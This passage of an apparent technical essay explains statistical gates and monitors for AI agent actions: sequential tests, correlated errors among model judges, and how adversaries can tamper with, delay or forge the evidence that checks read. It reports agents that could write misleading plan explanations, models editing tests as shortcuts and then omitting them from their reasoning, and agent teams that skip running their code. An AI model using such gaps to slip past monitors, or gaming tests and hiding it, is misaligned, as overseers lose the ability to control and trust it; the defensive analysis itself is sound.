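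A monitor that averages e-values as they arrive has to fix their weights in advance. *Admissible online closed testing must employ e-values* (2024) rules out the ordinary equal-weighted average for online tests under arbitrary dependence. Suppose the first e-value is 20 with probability 5% and otherwise zero, and the second is 40 with probability 2.5% and otherwise zero, and the two are never both positive. Both are valid, but a monitor that halts when the running average reaches 20 would halt 7.5% of good runs by the second action. If the weights are fixed and add up to at most one, the weighted total can only grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 in a good run is at most 5%.

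### A limit on failures among released outputs

Some operators are mainly responsible for what they release. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that runs its own clinical question-answering model and updates it weekly. Its contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check of dosages, contraindications or citations, and this limit applies at all times. Selective risk is the failure rate among released outputs.

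The model gives each answer a score, with lower scores meaning more confidence. The system releases an answer if its score is at or below a cut-off. It considers 15 cut-offs, each with its own e-process that grows as evidence accumulates that the cut-off is safe. Each e-process resembles the second gambler in the gate, who bets that an action is acceptable.

For each cut-off, the system uses only the answers that the cut-off would have released, so answers above it leave its evidence unchanged. With a 5% limit and a stake of 0.5, a released answer that passes the automatic check multiplies the evidence by 1.025, and one that fails multiplies it by 0.525, so one failure cancels about 26 passes.

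Testing 15 cut-offs gives 15 chances to certify an unsafe one, so the method divides its error budget among them. When the overall error parameter δ is 10%, the evidence for a cut-off must reach 300 before the method certifies it. The system then uses the most permissive certified cut-off, and releases nothing if none is certified.

Certification can be slow under a strict limit. The method sets its stake from the average result so far, and that stake is small near a 5% limit. Under its formula, certifying a cut-off takes about 2,060 answers at 5% and about 95 at 20%, even with a perfect record. A calibration phase before deployment can supply some of these answers.

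Khosravi and Huo prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ and at every moment,

failure rate among released answers ≤ limit + slack,

where the slack shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of answers released. It is unavoidable, because a single failure in the first released answer makes the failure rate 100%. Even at one fixed time, a standard bound at 90% confidence needs about 11 percentage points of slack after 100 answers and about one after 10,000. A bound for all times needs more. With δ at 10%, the theorem's overall probability is only 80%, which seems low for a hospital's contract.

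The proof also assumes that the model and its scoring rule are fixed before each answer's check result arrives, and that looser cut-offs do not have lower failure rates. Once a cut-off becomes safe, it must stay safe, apart from an allowance for drift that loosens the bound. In a live test on mathematics problems with a model that kept learning, the highest safe cut-off fell three times in eight rounds. A version of the method for such cases periodically discards its certificates and starts again, which uses up roughly 100 to 400 rounds each time.

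### How well selective acting worked

Khosravi and Huo tested the method on eight sets of medical, legal, financial, scientific and mathematics questions, with six limits from 5% to 30%. The method stayed within its limit in all 480 simulated streams. Conformal risk control, calibrated once beforehand, also stayed within every limit, but it released nothing in 26 of the 48 combinations of question set and limit, compared with 15 for the new method.

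For the main comparison, the researchers used the lowest error limit at which at least one of three methods calibrated beforehand released any answers. Selective acting then released 53% of answers on average. On the medical licensing questions, where the limit was 20%, it released 39% of answers, and 11.4% of those were wrong. At the hospital's 5% limit, it released no answers to these questions. It released answers at 5% only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems where just 5% of the model's answers were wrong before any were withheld.

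Each stream went through the same questions 30 times in shuffled order, so the streams are less varied than you might expect from their number. In tests designed to imitate sudden changes in difficulty, the method again never broke a limit, but it released nothing in nine of 16 settings.

The slack also matters in practice. In the live mathematics test, which had a limit of 40%, the researchers counted a violation only if the failure rate exceeded the limit plus the slack after the first 500 releases. They counted no violations, although the running failure rate reached 57.7%. A hospital with the same results would have breached the contract if it allowed no temporary excess over the limit.

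In all these guarantees, a failure is whatever the verifier rejects. If the hospital's verifier checks only doses and citations, an answer can pass and still harm a patient in another way. The method also normally runs the verifier on withheld answers, because otherwise it has no evidence that a looser cut-off is safe. Checking only a random fraction of them preserves the guarantee, but gathering that evidence takes longer.

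If a verifier is cheap and fast enough to run before release, the operator should withhold every answer that fails. Selective acting is useful when the verdict arrives later, such as when staff audit answers the next day. No automatic verifier can reliably decide whether an agent's email or form was harmful, and the researchers leave imperfect verifiers for future work.

A very low harm rate is also hard to certify. Showing that at most one released action in 10,000 is harmful takes about 57,000 labelled actions in a row with no harmful ones, even with the largest valid stake.

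### Final answer, step or whole run

A guarantee also depends on what counts as one case. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, study agents that look up documents, call tools and then answer. If the system judges only the final answer, it can accept a run in which the agent relied on the wrong document but produced a plausible reply. They write the rate of accepted failures as

(accepted runs with a bad answer) + (accepted runs with a good-looking answer but an earlier failure).

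A limit on the first term does not limit the second. If 4 runs in 100 fall into the first group and 10 into the second, a system that checks only answers will report 4% when the rate for whole runs is 14%.

Their method gives each step a risk score and combines these into a run score, which is 1 minus the product of (1 − score) over the steps. Twenty steps that each score 5% give a run score of 64%. It then calibrates a cut-off on past runs, under the same exchangeability assumption as the calibrated monitors described earlier.

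In the most realistic test, a scripted agent without a language model answered questions from Wikipedia passages. After the researchers made the tasks harder, calibrating on final answers gave an accepted failure rate of 35.5%, against a target of 8%. Scoring whole runs with a fixed cut-off gave 22.9%, so the choice of unit was not enough by itself to meet the target. The full method, which also adjusts for drift, gave 5.5%.

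That 5.5% is a share of all runs. The full method intervened in 86.4% of runs and accepted only 13.6%, so about 40% of the accepted runs had failed. An operator who took 5.5% as the failure rate among accepted runs would greatly underestimate the risk. Khosravi and Huo limit the failure rate among released outputs, which is probably the guarantee such an operator expects.

The number of attempts also matters. In the prompt injection test described earlier, Gao grouped attempts in tens because a false alarm on any retry would require a review. He then regrouped the same scores, and for each regrouping he recalibrated a monitor that read only the visible transcript to a 5% limit on false alarms.

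| Attempts counted as one case | Unsafe cases caught |
|---|---|
| 1 | 36% |
| 3 | 19% |
| 5 | 9% |
| 10 | 5% |

The exact figures are uncertain because the set of unsafe cases also changed with the grouping, and the first row has only 14 of them. But a threshold calibrated for single attempts clearly can't support a guarantee about tasks that the agent may retry ten times.

Even when the false alarm rate is measured over the right unit, a deployment can stay within its overall limit while the users of one tool get nearly all the false blocks. With ten attempts per case, this monitor's overall false alarm rate was 2.7%, well within the limit. Both of its false alarms were on tasks in Slack, a workplace chat program, where the rate was 14%. Two alarms are too few to establish a pattern.

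## Do repeated checks by the same model count as separate evidence?

The gate in the running example multiplies the likelihood ratios of its checks. This is correct only if the checks are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether an action is harmful, knowing one verdict doesn't help us predict the next. Ten verdicts from one language model are unlikely to meet this condition, because the same model reads the same plan each time.

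Suppose the judge (the language model that gives verdicts) never flags a particular 5% of harmful actions, perhaps because it doesn't know that a certain command deletes backups. It flags the rest 70% of the time, as before. The gate approves all of the unflagged 5% after five straight passes, the minimum for approval. It also approves 0.6% of the other harmful actions, so the false approval rate rises from 0.6% to about 5.6%. Requiring seven or even seventy straight passes would remove most of the other false approvals but couldn't bring the rate below 5%. Similarly, if the judge always flags a particular 5% of acceptable actions, false blocks rise from 1.9% to 6.8%.

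The blind spot lowers the overall flag rate for harmful actions only from 70% to 66.5%, so checking each labelled example once would hardly reveal it. An operator could detect it by running the judge ten times on each of 100 harmful actions. If the checks were independent, the same action would almost never pass all ten. With the blind spot, about five of the 100 actions would pass all ten checks.

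### Random errors and shared errors

Repetition removes the randomness in a judge's verdicts, but it also makes the judge's consistent mistakes more certain. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, separate the two. They had two small models score their own solutions to mathematics, coding and puzzle problems. For a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, let p be the probability that the model scores the incorrect one at least as high. Then

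p = p² + p(1 − p).

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Averaging many scores usually pushes p towards 0 if the model tends to prefer the correct solution, and towards 1 if it tends to prefer the incorrect one. The variance disappears in both cases, but the bias disappears only in the first.

As the models repeated their evaluations, variance generally fell and bias levelled off. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that bias would make up 91% to 99% of the remaining error. A high share is almost guaranteed by definition, since a perfectly consistent judge has no variance. More importantly, a lot of error remained. Even with the researchers' own scoring method, the models picked a correct solution 14.3 percentage points less often, on average, than a perfect judge would have from the same 128 candidates.

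In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) state that more votes help only when the correct answer's expected share of the votes exceeds that of the most popular wrong answer. A gate's check has only two possible verdicts, so all the wrong votes agree, and majority voting helps only on actions that the judge gets right more than half the time.

Longer reasoning doesn't reliably correct a model's errors either. When the model Qwen3-8B first gave a wrong answer without reasoning, it gave the same wrong answer after full reasoning in 26% to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset. Shen and Yao also had it choose between an answer from partway through its reasoning and its final answer. When only the earlier answer was right, it chose that answer at most 7% of the time.

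### What another pass is really worth

The correct statistic uses the probability of each verdict given the earlier ones:

L = [f₁(z₁) × f₁(z₂ | z₁) × f₁(z₃ | z₁, z₂) × …] / [f₀(z₁) × f₀(z₂ | z₁) × f₀(z₃ | z₁, z₂) × …].

Suppose the judge treats the blind-spot actions exactly like acceptable ones and flags them 10% of the time. With each pass, the probability that the action, if harmful, lies in the blind spot rises, from 5% at the start to 93% after five straight passes. A harmful action is then almost as likely as an acceptable one to pass again, so a sixth pass adds little evidence that the action is acceptable.

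| Passes in a row | Ratio if checks were independent | Correct ratio | Evidence from the latest pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2.7 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1/27 | 1/12 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 1/243 | 1/19 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 1/2,187 | 1/20 | 0.02 |

If the checks were independent, each pass would contribute 1.10. The correct ratio can't fall below 1/20, and approval requires a ratio of 1/95 or lower, so a gate that used the correct ratio would never approve an action based on this judge's checks alone. It would stay within the 1% limit but leave nearly every acceptable action on hold.

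According to *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026), when a hidden factor such as a blind spot affects several verdicts, the operator should average the probabilities over that factor under each hypothesis, then divide one average by the other. Dividing first and then averaging the ratios does not in general give valid evidence.

Wald's optimality theorem doesn't cover dependent checks, but *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of the statistician T. L. Lai's work, explains that the SPRT remains nearly optimal for them if the average evidence per observation converges quickly enough to a finite limit. When the same model repeatedly checks an acceptable action, that average shrinks to zero, so the usual estimate of the number of checks, the threshold divided by the evidence per check, has no finite value. *On the Sequential Test and Distributed Detection* (2026)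 adds that without conditional independence, a test with two thresholds is generally not the best one. The ratio alone no longer shows whether to continue. If the ratio is 1/19 after five passes from one judge, another verdict from that judge adds almost no evidence, but a different kind of check might add enough to decide.

### Different models make the same mistakes

An operator could ask a second model instead. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that different models often make the same errors. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

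Researchers often summarise this overlap as an effective number of judges, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found that they were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Changing the prompt or the temperature (the setting for randomness) made almost no difference, and having the models reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. The panel was still worth only 2.7 judges on questions where at least 80% of people agreed. Looking only at those questions reduces the effect of ambiguous ones, where disagreement with the official answer could look like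 a shared mistake.

Stronger judges still make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together, the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

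A correlation that high would make the example gate block too many acceptable actions. Suppose two judges have the usual flag rates and their errors have a correlation of 0.56 among both acceptable and harmful actions. Then 6.0% of acceptable actions get two flags, instead of 1%, so blocking after two flags already exceeds the gate's 5% limit. The correct likelihood ratio after two flags is about 10, which is too low to justify blocking, but the gate uses 49. A second pass supplies less than a third of the evidence that the gate's calculation assigns to it.

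Adding more judges can't always make up for their shared errors. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) represents these errors with a hidden difficulty that affects every judge. Even with infinitely many judges and the best possible voting rule, the panel errs whenever a case is so difficult that most judges get it wrong. If each judge is 90% accurate and the hidden correlation is 0.5, the panel's error rate can't fall below 3.5%.

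### Agreement about what to check

Before a gate can check a rule, something has to decide whether the check needs code or judgement. Code can confirm that a company has kept its logs for 24 months, but deciding whether a disclosure is adequate takes judgement. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, asked four models to sort conditions like these. On legal text, the models erred in different directions, and when they agreed unanimously that code would do, they were right 97% of the time. On 73 conditions from the rules of a working credit agent, all four leaned towards code. They agreed unanimously on 41 of these conditions and were wrong about seven of the 41. Such mistakes are dangerous because a gate that relies on the code never escalates the question to a judge or a person.

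Rhodes also tried two ways of catching these mistakes with more model verdicts. The first admitted a coded check if it agreed with a reference judge. Among legal conditions where the judge's verdict varied from case to case, 67% of those admitted were suitable for code, barely more than the 62% among all such conditions. The second measured whether a model read the same record the same way five times. On the 20 conditions tested, this consistency was no better than chance at separating conditions that were suitable for code from those that weren't, because the models were usually consistent on both.

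Adding reviewers can also lead to less checking. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager and eight coders running on the same model shared it. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was on average 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The team was less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice the harm, and to fix it after noticing.

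These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap across five models, though the model that labelled them was given each run's outcome, which may have inflated this figure. On a news recommendation task, the gap for Mythos Preview was only three points. Peer review didn't reliably help on either task, even when Srinivasan and colleagues told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. The best results came from naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and giving the team a written safety specification. Before counting eight approvals as eight checks, an operator should therefore find out whether anyone ran the program.

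### Where fresh evidence comes from

Running something often reveals facts that reading the plan can't. A dry run, which simulates a command without carrying it out, can show which files the command would delete, but not whether the user wanted to keep them. Rhodes accepts a coded check only if it reads records that the agent can't write, since a field such as "customer consent logged" is otherwise just the agent's own account. The check's result must also change when someone alters the record, but not when they merely reword it. These tests rejected five of the seven conditions that the four models had wrongly approved, but they also rejected many good ones. Passing them also doesn't prove that a check is complete. One rule had three requirements, and its check covered only one.

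Written guidelines can give a judge knowledge it lacks. Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, test this on agents that diagnose abdominal diseases. They start from the conditional likelihood ratio of each step given the earlier ones. Nobody can calculate that for free text, so they substitute a model's rating of how well each step fits the clinical guideline for the proposed diagnosis. The system sums the ratings on a log-odds scale, giving older steps less weight, and then uses 100 labelled runs to turn the total into a probability that the diagnosis is correct. The table shows what each addition achieved with the smaller of two models.

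| Added in turn | Correct run scored above an incorrect one | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge sees only the diagnosis | 65% | 0.37 |
| The agent's steps | 69% | 0.37 |
| A written guideline | 79% | 0.26 |
| Accumulation over steps | 85% | 0.22 |
| Calibration | 86% | 0.04 |

Calibration error is the typical gap between the stated probability and how often the diagnosis is right. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the guideline with an empty placeholder and kept everything else, the first figure fell from 86% to 63%, so the result depended heavily on the guideline's content. Many agent tasks have no equivalent of a clinical guideline, though, and a judge that follows an incomplete one will have the same gaps.

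Another model is most useful if it makes mistakes on different cases. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found an error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and smaller open-weight ones. Adding five of the smaller models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a separate set of safety judgements, the mixed panel did better (71.3% against 68.0%). Operators should therefore measure a panel's accuracy as well as its independence.

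The second model should also answer before it sees the first one's verdict. Shen and Yao queried three other models whenever a small model's intermediate and final answers differed, and gave them only the question. On one set of multi-step questions, this raised accuracy from 59% to 66%. When a judge instead read all the models' answers and chose one, accuracy reached only about 61%. Independence probably doesn't account for the whole gain, because the three models likely included some stronger than the small one.

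People's errors seem to overlap less than models' errors do. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth four to six independent ones, about twice the figure for the nine models. This comparison favors people, because the majority human label also defined the correct answer, so a misconception that most people share would count as correct. For a gate, people's access to outside facts matters more than this difference in overlap.

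### What calibration can and cannot repair

*E-valuator* calibrates its threshold on whole sequences of scores, so the calibration data already include any tendency for mistakes to repeat. If the labelled harmful actions include blind-spot cases in their usual proportion, calibration can keep false approvals within 1% without the operator having to model the dependence between checks.

Calibration can't supply missing information, however. In the diagnosis experiment, it cut the calibration error from 0.22 to 0.04 but barely improved the ranking of correct and incorrect runs. The same limit applies to the gate. If blind-spot actions receive the same verdicts as acceptable ones, any rule based on those verdicts must approve both at the same rate. A gate that approved every acceptable action would therefore approve at least 5% of harmful ones. To approve no more than 1% of harmful actions,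 it can approve at most 20% of acceptable ones, whatever threshold the operator sets.

To release more of them safely, the operator needs a second check that provides new evidence. If this check runs before every approval in the original gate, it must catch at least 82% of the harmful actions that reach it, and it can block only about 3% of the acceptable ones. About nine in ten of those harmful actions come from the judge's blind spot. The operator should therefore test the second check on harmful actions that the judge has missed, because even excellent results on ordinary harmful actions could be little guide to how well it catches these.

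## What happens when someone shapes the evidence?

The repeated mistakes caused by a judge's blind spot are unintentional, but an agent with a forbidden goal, a user who wants a payment released, or an outsider who wants to disrupt a service has a reason to influence the checks. Statisticians call any such person or program an adversary. The extent to which the guarantees still hold depends on what the adversary can change. It may control only when testing stops, or everything the checks read.

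### Deciding when testing stops

The 5% and 1% limits hold even if a user can stop the checks at any point after seeing every result so far, because Ville's inequality covers the worst possible stopping time.

The gate has to keep one continuous record for each action, carrying the old ratio over when an action is resubmitted. If the ratio restarts at 1, every submission has its own chance of a false approval. At the example gate's actual rate of 0.6%, ten fresh starts would raise the chance of at least one false approval to about 6%. The gate also has to count the result of every check it runs. Otherwise, anyone who can discard a result after seeing it can choose which evidence counts, as well as control the timing.

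### Choosing the odds within known limits

A stronger adversary influences how likely each result is. In *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*, Modak, Bakshi and colleagues (2025) give this adversary a set of distributions, P, for acceptable actions and another set, Q, for harmful ones. Before each check, the adversary picks any distribution from the relevant set and may base the choice on all earlier results. The tester knows both sets but not which distribution was picked. The sets must be closed, convex and disjoint, and any result that is possible under one distribution must be possible under all of them. Convexity is a natural requirement, because an adversary who can pick either of two distributions can also choose between them at random.

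The tester prepares for the two distributions, one from each set, that are hardest to tell apart. KL divergence isn't symmetric, so there can be two such pairs:

- p₀* and q₀* minimize D(p‖q), the average evidence per check when the action is acceptable;
- p₁* and q₁* minimize D(q‖p), the average evidence per check when the action is harmful.

The modified SPRT keeps one sum of the evidence for approving the action and another for blocking it. After every check, it adds log(p₀*/q₀*) to the approval sum and log(q₁*/p₁*) to the blocking sum. The gate approves the action if the approval sum reaches log(1/beta) and blocks it if the blocking sum reaches log(1/alpha).

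The error limits hold because the adversary cannot make a bet on the wrong hypothesis favourable. The ratio p₀*/q₀* averages at most 1 under any harmful distribution q. If some q gave a higher average, mixing a little of it into q₀* would produce a harmful distribution closer to p₀*, but q₀* was chosen as the closest. Ville's inequality then limits false approvals to beta, and the same argument limits false blocks to alpha.

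The adversary can't stall the test either. For any acceptable distribution p, the average of log(p₀*/q₀*) equals D(p‖q₀*) − D(p‖p₀*). A version of Pythagoras's theorem for KL divergence says that

D(p‖q₀*) ≥ D(p‖p₀*) + D(p₀*‖q₀*),

so the average is at least D(p₀*‖q₀*). The evidence for approval may climb faster than this minimum rate but never more slowly, whatever the adversary picks. Results that stay within the known sets therefore can't remain inconclusive forever.

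In the running example, suppose checks flag acceptable actions between 2% and 10% of the time and harmful ones between 70% and 95% of the time. The closest pair is 10% and 70% in both directions, so the modified test is the same as the operator's existing gate. An adversary who adjusts the rates within these ranges after every result can't raise the average number of checks above 7.2 for an acceptable action or 4.8 for a harmful one. With constant rates of 10% and 70%, the averages were 6.3 and 3.9.

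The gate needs two sums when a check has more than two results. Suppose a check can return "pass", "unsure" or "flag", and acceptable actions produce these 80%, 10% and 10% of the time. Harmful actions produce them 20%, 20% and 60% of the time, or 10%, 70% and 20%, or in any blend of the two patterns. For approvals, the closest harmful distribution is the 20/20/60 pattern. For blocks, it is a blend with roughly 18%, 28% and 53%, and using it guarantees an average of at least 0.92 units of evidence per check against any harmful action. If the gate also used that blend for approvals, a harmful action with the 20/20/60 pattern would multiply the approval evidence by 1.06 per check on average, so the 1% limit would no longer be guaranteed.

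Modak and colleagues also prove that no test can do better as the error limits shrink. If both limits equal β, the worst-case average number of checks approaches log(1/β)/D(p₀*‖q₀*) for acceptable actions and log(1/β)/D(q₁*‖p₁*) for harmful ones. A test of fixed size can't match both rates at once. The proof uses an adversary who ignores the past and draws every result from the closest pair. To a first approximation, this adversary forces as many checks on average as one who reacts to every result, so operators can plan for the simpler one.

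### Altering some of the results

Suppose the operator knows how the checks normally behave, but an adversary can tamper with a limited share of the results. Whatever the earlier results, the adversary can shift the probability of a flag on the next check by up to 0.1. Checks may then flag acceptable actions 20% of the time and harmful ones only 60% of the time. With its usual multipliers, the gate would block about 12% of acceptable actions and approve 3.0% of harmful ones.

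The statistician Peter Huber worked out the best defence in 1965. The tester finds the worst pair of distributions the tampering could produce and runs an ordinary likelihood ratio test between them. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) restates Huber's formulas, which give flag rates of 20% and 60% here. A flag then multiplies the ratio by 3 instead of 7, and a pass divides it by 2 instead of 3. The next table uses Wald's approximation for the averages and assumes the tampering is always at its worst.

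| Largest shift in the flag rate | A flag multiplies by | A pass divides by | Straight passes to approve | Checks per acceptable action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 5.3 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 12.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 14 | 51 |
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 28 | about 200 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 | never | no limit |

An adversary who can shift each flag rate by 0.1 multiplies the average number of checks by about 2.4. With a shift of 0.3, the adversary can make both kinds of action draw flags 40% of the time, and no test can distinguish them. In general, this happens once the adversary can shift each distribution by half the total variation distance between them. For a check with two results, that is half the difference between the flag rates.

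This protection requires more checks even when nobody tampers with the evidence. The gate built for a shift of 0.1 runs 9.5 checks on average for an ordinary acceptable action, compared with 6.3 for the original gate (both calculated exactly).

When a check returns a detailed score, Huber's test uses the score's ordinary likelihood ratio but clips it, replacing any value beyond an upper or lower limit with that limit. Without clipping, one extreme result can decide the whole test. For example, a password in an outgoing message might be 10,000 times as likely from a harmful action as from an acceptable one, and the gate would normally block at once. But if one result in a hundred may be fake, no single result can count for more than a factor of 99 under Huber's formulas, because there is always that chance that the result is fake.

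Huber did not explain how to set the thresholds for a chosen error limit. Saha and Ramdas fill this gap with an always-valid version. They divide each clipped ratio by an upper bound on its average for an acceptable action under the permitted tampering. If the tampering can shift probabilities by up to ε and the clipping limits are c′ and c″, that bound is

(average clipped ratio without tampering) + ε × (c″ − c′).

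After the division, betting against an acceptable action is never favourable, so the gate can still block when the evidence reaches 1/alpha. This holds even if the adversary sees all past results before choosing how to tamper with the next one. In simulations where 1% of the data came from a distribution prone to extreme values, the evidence swung erratically in the ordinary test but did not build up against a true null hypothesis in the robust test.

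The limit on tampering also depends on the adversary's type of access. Vallinayagam and colleagues compare three types, and the table shows each one in the running example.

| Access to one result in ten | Flag rate for acceptable actions | Flag rate for harmful actions | Share at which no test works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting results picked at random | 19% | 63% | 37.5% |
| Changing results of its choice | 20% | 60% | 30% |
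| Deleting results of its choice | 11% | 67% | 60% |

Deletion does the least damage here because the adversary can hide a flag but can't create a pass. An operator who prevents log entries from being rewritten, but not from being deleted, has therefore removed much of the danger. The paper also shows that the adversary gains little from seeing the whole data set before acting. Up to a constant factor in the number of observations, this is no worse for the tester than letting the adversary tamper with a slightly larger share of the data.

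### How much tampering to assume

A limit on the share of verdicts an adversary can change is awkward for a gate that runs only five or six checks. The operator may instead know that an adversary could change at most one verdict, without knowing which. Turning a pass into a flag multiplies the ratio by 21 (from 1/3 to 7), so both thresholds have to be 21 times as strict. The gate blocks at 420 instead of 20 and approves at 1/2,100 instead of 1/100, which takes four straight flags or seven straight passes. Both error limits then hold however the adversary chooses the verdict.

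The operator can also reduce the number of checks by considering who would want to tamper with the evidence. The limit on false blocks depends only on how acceptable actions behave, and the limit on false approvals depends only on how harmful ones do. Somebody who wants a harmful action to go ahead has no reason to make acceptable actions look bad. If tampering can change only the flag rate for harmful actions, from 70% to 60%, a flag multiplies the ratio by 6 and a pass divides it by 2.25. The average acceptable action then needs about 7.6 checks instead of 12.5. The operator should guard against both kinds of tampering only where somebody, such as a competitor or a vandal, might gain from blocking legitimate work.

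Misjudging the share of results an adversary can alter can greatly increase the number of observations needed. Vallinayagam and colleagues construct a case with three possible results, one of which is rare but conclusive. Suppose this rare result appears for 0.2% of harmful actions and never for acceptable ones, while the other two are almost equally common for both. An adversary who can alter one result in a thousand can make the rare result equally common for harmful and acceptable actions. The tester must then rely on the other two results, and the estimated number of observations rises about thirtyfold.

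They prove that in cases like this, even a relatively tiny overestimate of the tampering can greatly increase the number of observations needed. A tiny underestimate can be worse, because the test then gives rare results too much weight, and one of its error rates can approach 100% as observations accumulate. In the running example, the damage grows more gradually because both results are common. An operator whose gate depends on a rare, decisive signal, such as a match with a list of known malicious addresses, should work out what happens if someone forges or removes that signal.

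### Holding an action under attack

Instead of approving or blocking an action, a test can abstain and hand the decision to someone else, as a partly automated car might return control to its driver. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (Managoli, Sahasranand and Prabhakaran, 2025) describes such a test, in which abstaining counts as an error only if nobody has tampered with the data. The test collects a fixed number of results, chooses a hypothesis if the observed frequencies are close enough to it, and otherwise abstains.

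Suppose the operator runs 100 checks on one version of an agent before release. Acceptable versions get about 10 flags and harmful ones about 70. An adversary who can change 35 results can bring the harmful version down to about 35 flags or the acceptable one up to about 45, so no single cut-off reliably separates them. If the operator instead approves at 20 flags or fewer, blocks at 55 or more, and abstains in between, the adversary can force a wrong decision only if a harmful version originally got 55 flags or fewer, or an acceptable one got at least 20. Each happens less than 0.3% of the time. Without tampering, the test abstains or errs on fewer than one version in a thousand.

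With enough results, letting the test abstain raises the share of tampered results it can withstand from 30% to almost 60%. Managoli and colleagues also find that, once the tester has fixed the error rates for clean data, reducing one kind of wrong decision under attack doesn't increase the other. The test can withstand more tampering because it doesn't always have to reach a decision. An adversary can still prevent a decision, but can no longer choose which wrong decision the test makes.

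Some adversaries aim only to prevent a decision. Pan, Li and Tan (2022), in *Asymptotic Nash Equilibrium for the M-ary Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Game*, model a contest between a tester who wants to finish quickly and an adversary who wants to prolong the test. The adversary knows which hypothesis is true and can distort the results by a bounded amount. The researchers find strategies for both sides that neither could improve on by changing alone, as the tolerated error rate approaches zero. The distortion has to be small enough that the hypotheses still differ, so the adversary can delay the decision but not forever.

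Delay is enough to defeat a gate with a fixed number of checks. An example is the gate built for a shift of 0.1, when it is limited to ten checks per action.

| Still undecided after ten checks | Nobody tampers | Flag rates shifted by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable actions | 25% | 58% |
| Harmful actions | 11% | 28% |

If the gate approves actions still undecided at the check limit, it lets through at least 28% of harmful actions under attack, although its thresholds guarantee at most 1%. If it blocks them, it stops about 60% of acceptable actions. Even a cap of 20 checks would leave 13% of acceptable actions undecided. The choice of thresholds matters much less here than whether the gate approves or blocks undecided actions by default.

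Approving an action by default when its test ends undecided is dangerous because an adversary who controls only the timing can end the test early and get the action approved. The test then no longer limits false approvals. Blocking the action or continuing to hold it keeps that limit but lets an adversary disrupt legitimate work. Escalating to a person avoids both problems only while reviewers can keep up, and an attack that leaves more than half of all acceptable actions undecided would overwhelm most teams. Operators should therefore keep irreversible actions on hold and accept the disruption. For a draft or a change with a backup, approving by default may be reasonable if a monitor is watching the run.

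An operator can at least notice such an attack quickly, because it raises the share of undecided actions. If that share jumps from 25% to 58%, a CUSUM monitor with a threshold of log 1,000 would raise an alarm after about 28 actions, by Wald's approximation. The alarm would not distinguish tampering from an innocent change, such as a new kind of task that is harder to check. Either is a good reason to stop relying on the old flag rates.

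### Controlling all the evidence

An adversary who controls everything the checks read can make harmful actions produce the same distribution of results as acceptable ones. The effect is the same as if the checks shared a blind spot that covered every harmful action. The gate then approves harmful and acceptable actions at the same rate, whatever its threshold, number of checks or stopping rule, so if it approves at most 1% of harmful actions, it also approves at most 1% of acceptable ones.

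Few adversaries control every source, so the operator should identify who can write the information each check reads. Suppose one check reads the agent's explanation of its plan, and another reads a permission record that the agent can't edit. If the agent can write anything in the explanation, a pass on that check should leave the ratio unchanged. The gate then requires five straight passes from checks the agent can't influence, no matter how many of its explanations have passed.

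A flag on the explanation can still count towards a block. Its weight depends on the chance that an acceptable action would be flagged, and a dishonest agent behind a harmful action can't raise that chance. An operator can therefore use evidence from the agent to stop an action but not to approve it. This rule has no statistical drawback for blocking, but it slows approval, which makes independent sources more useful. It also fails if an outsider can plant incriminating text in the explanation, since acceptable actions would then be flagged more often than the operator assumed.

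### Distortion by training

Evidence can lose its value without anyone meaning to deceive. Suppose a developer penalizes a model for taking shortcuts, such as editing a test instead of fixing the program, and accidentally applies the penalty to the model's written reasoning too. Training can then reduce the penalties by making shortcuts rarer or by making the model less likely to mention them. For example, the model might leave 10% of its shortcuts out of its reasoning before this training and 40% afterwards.

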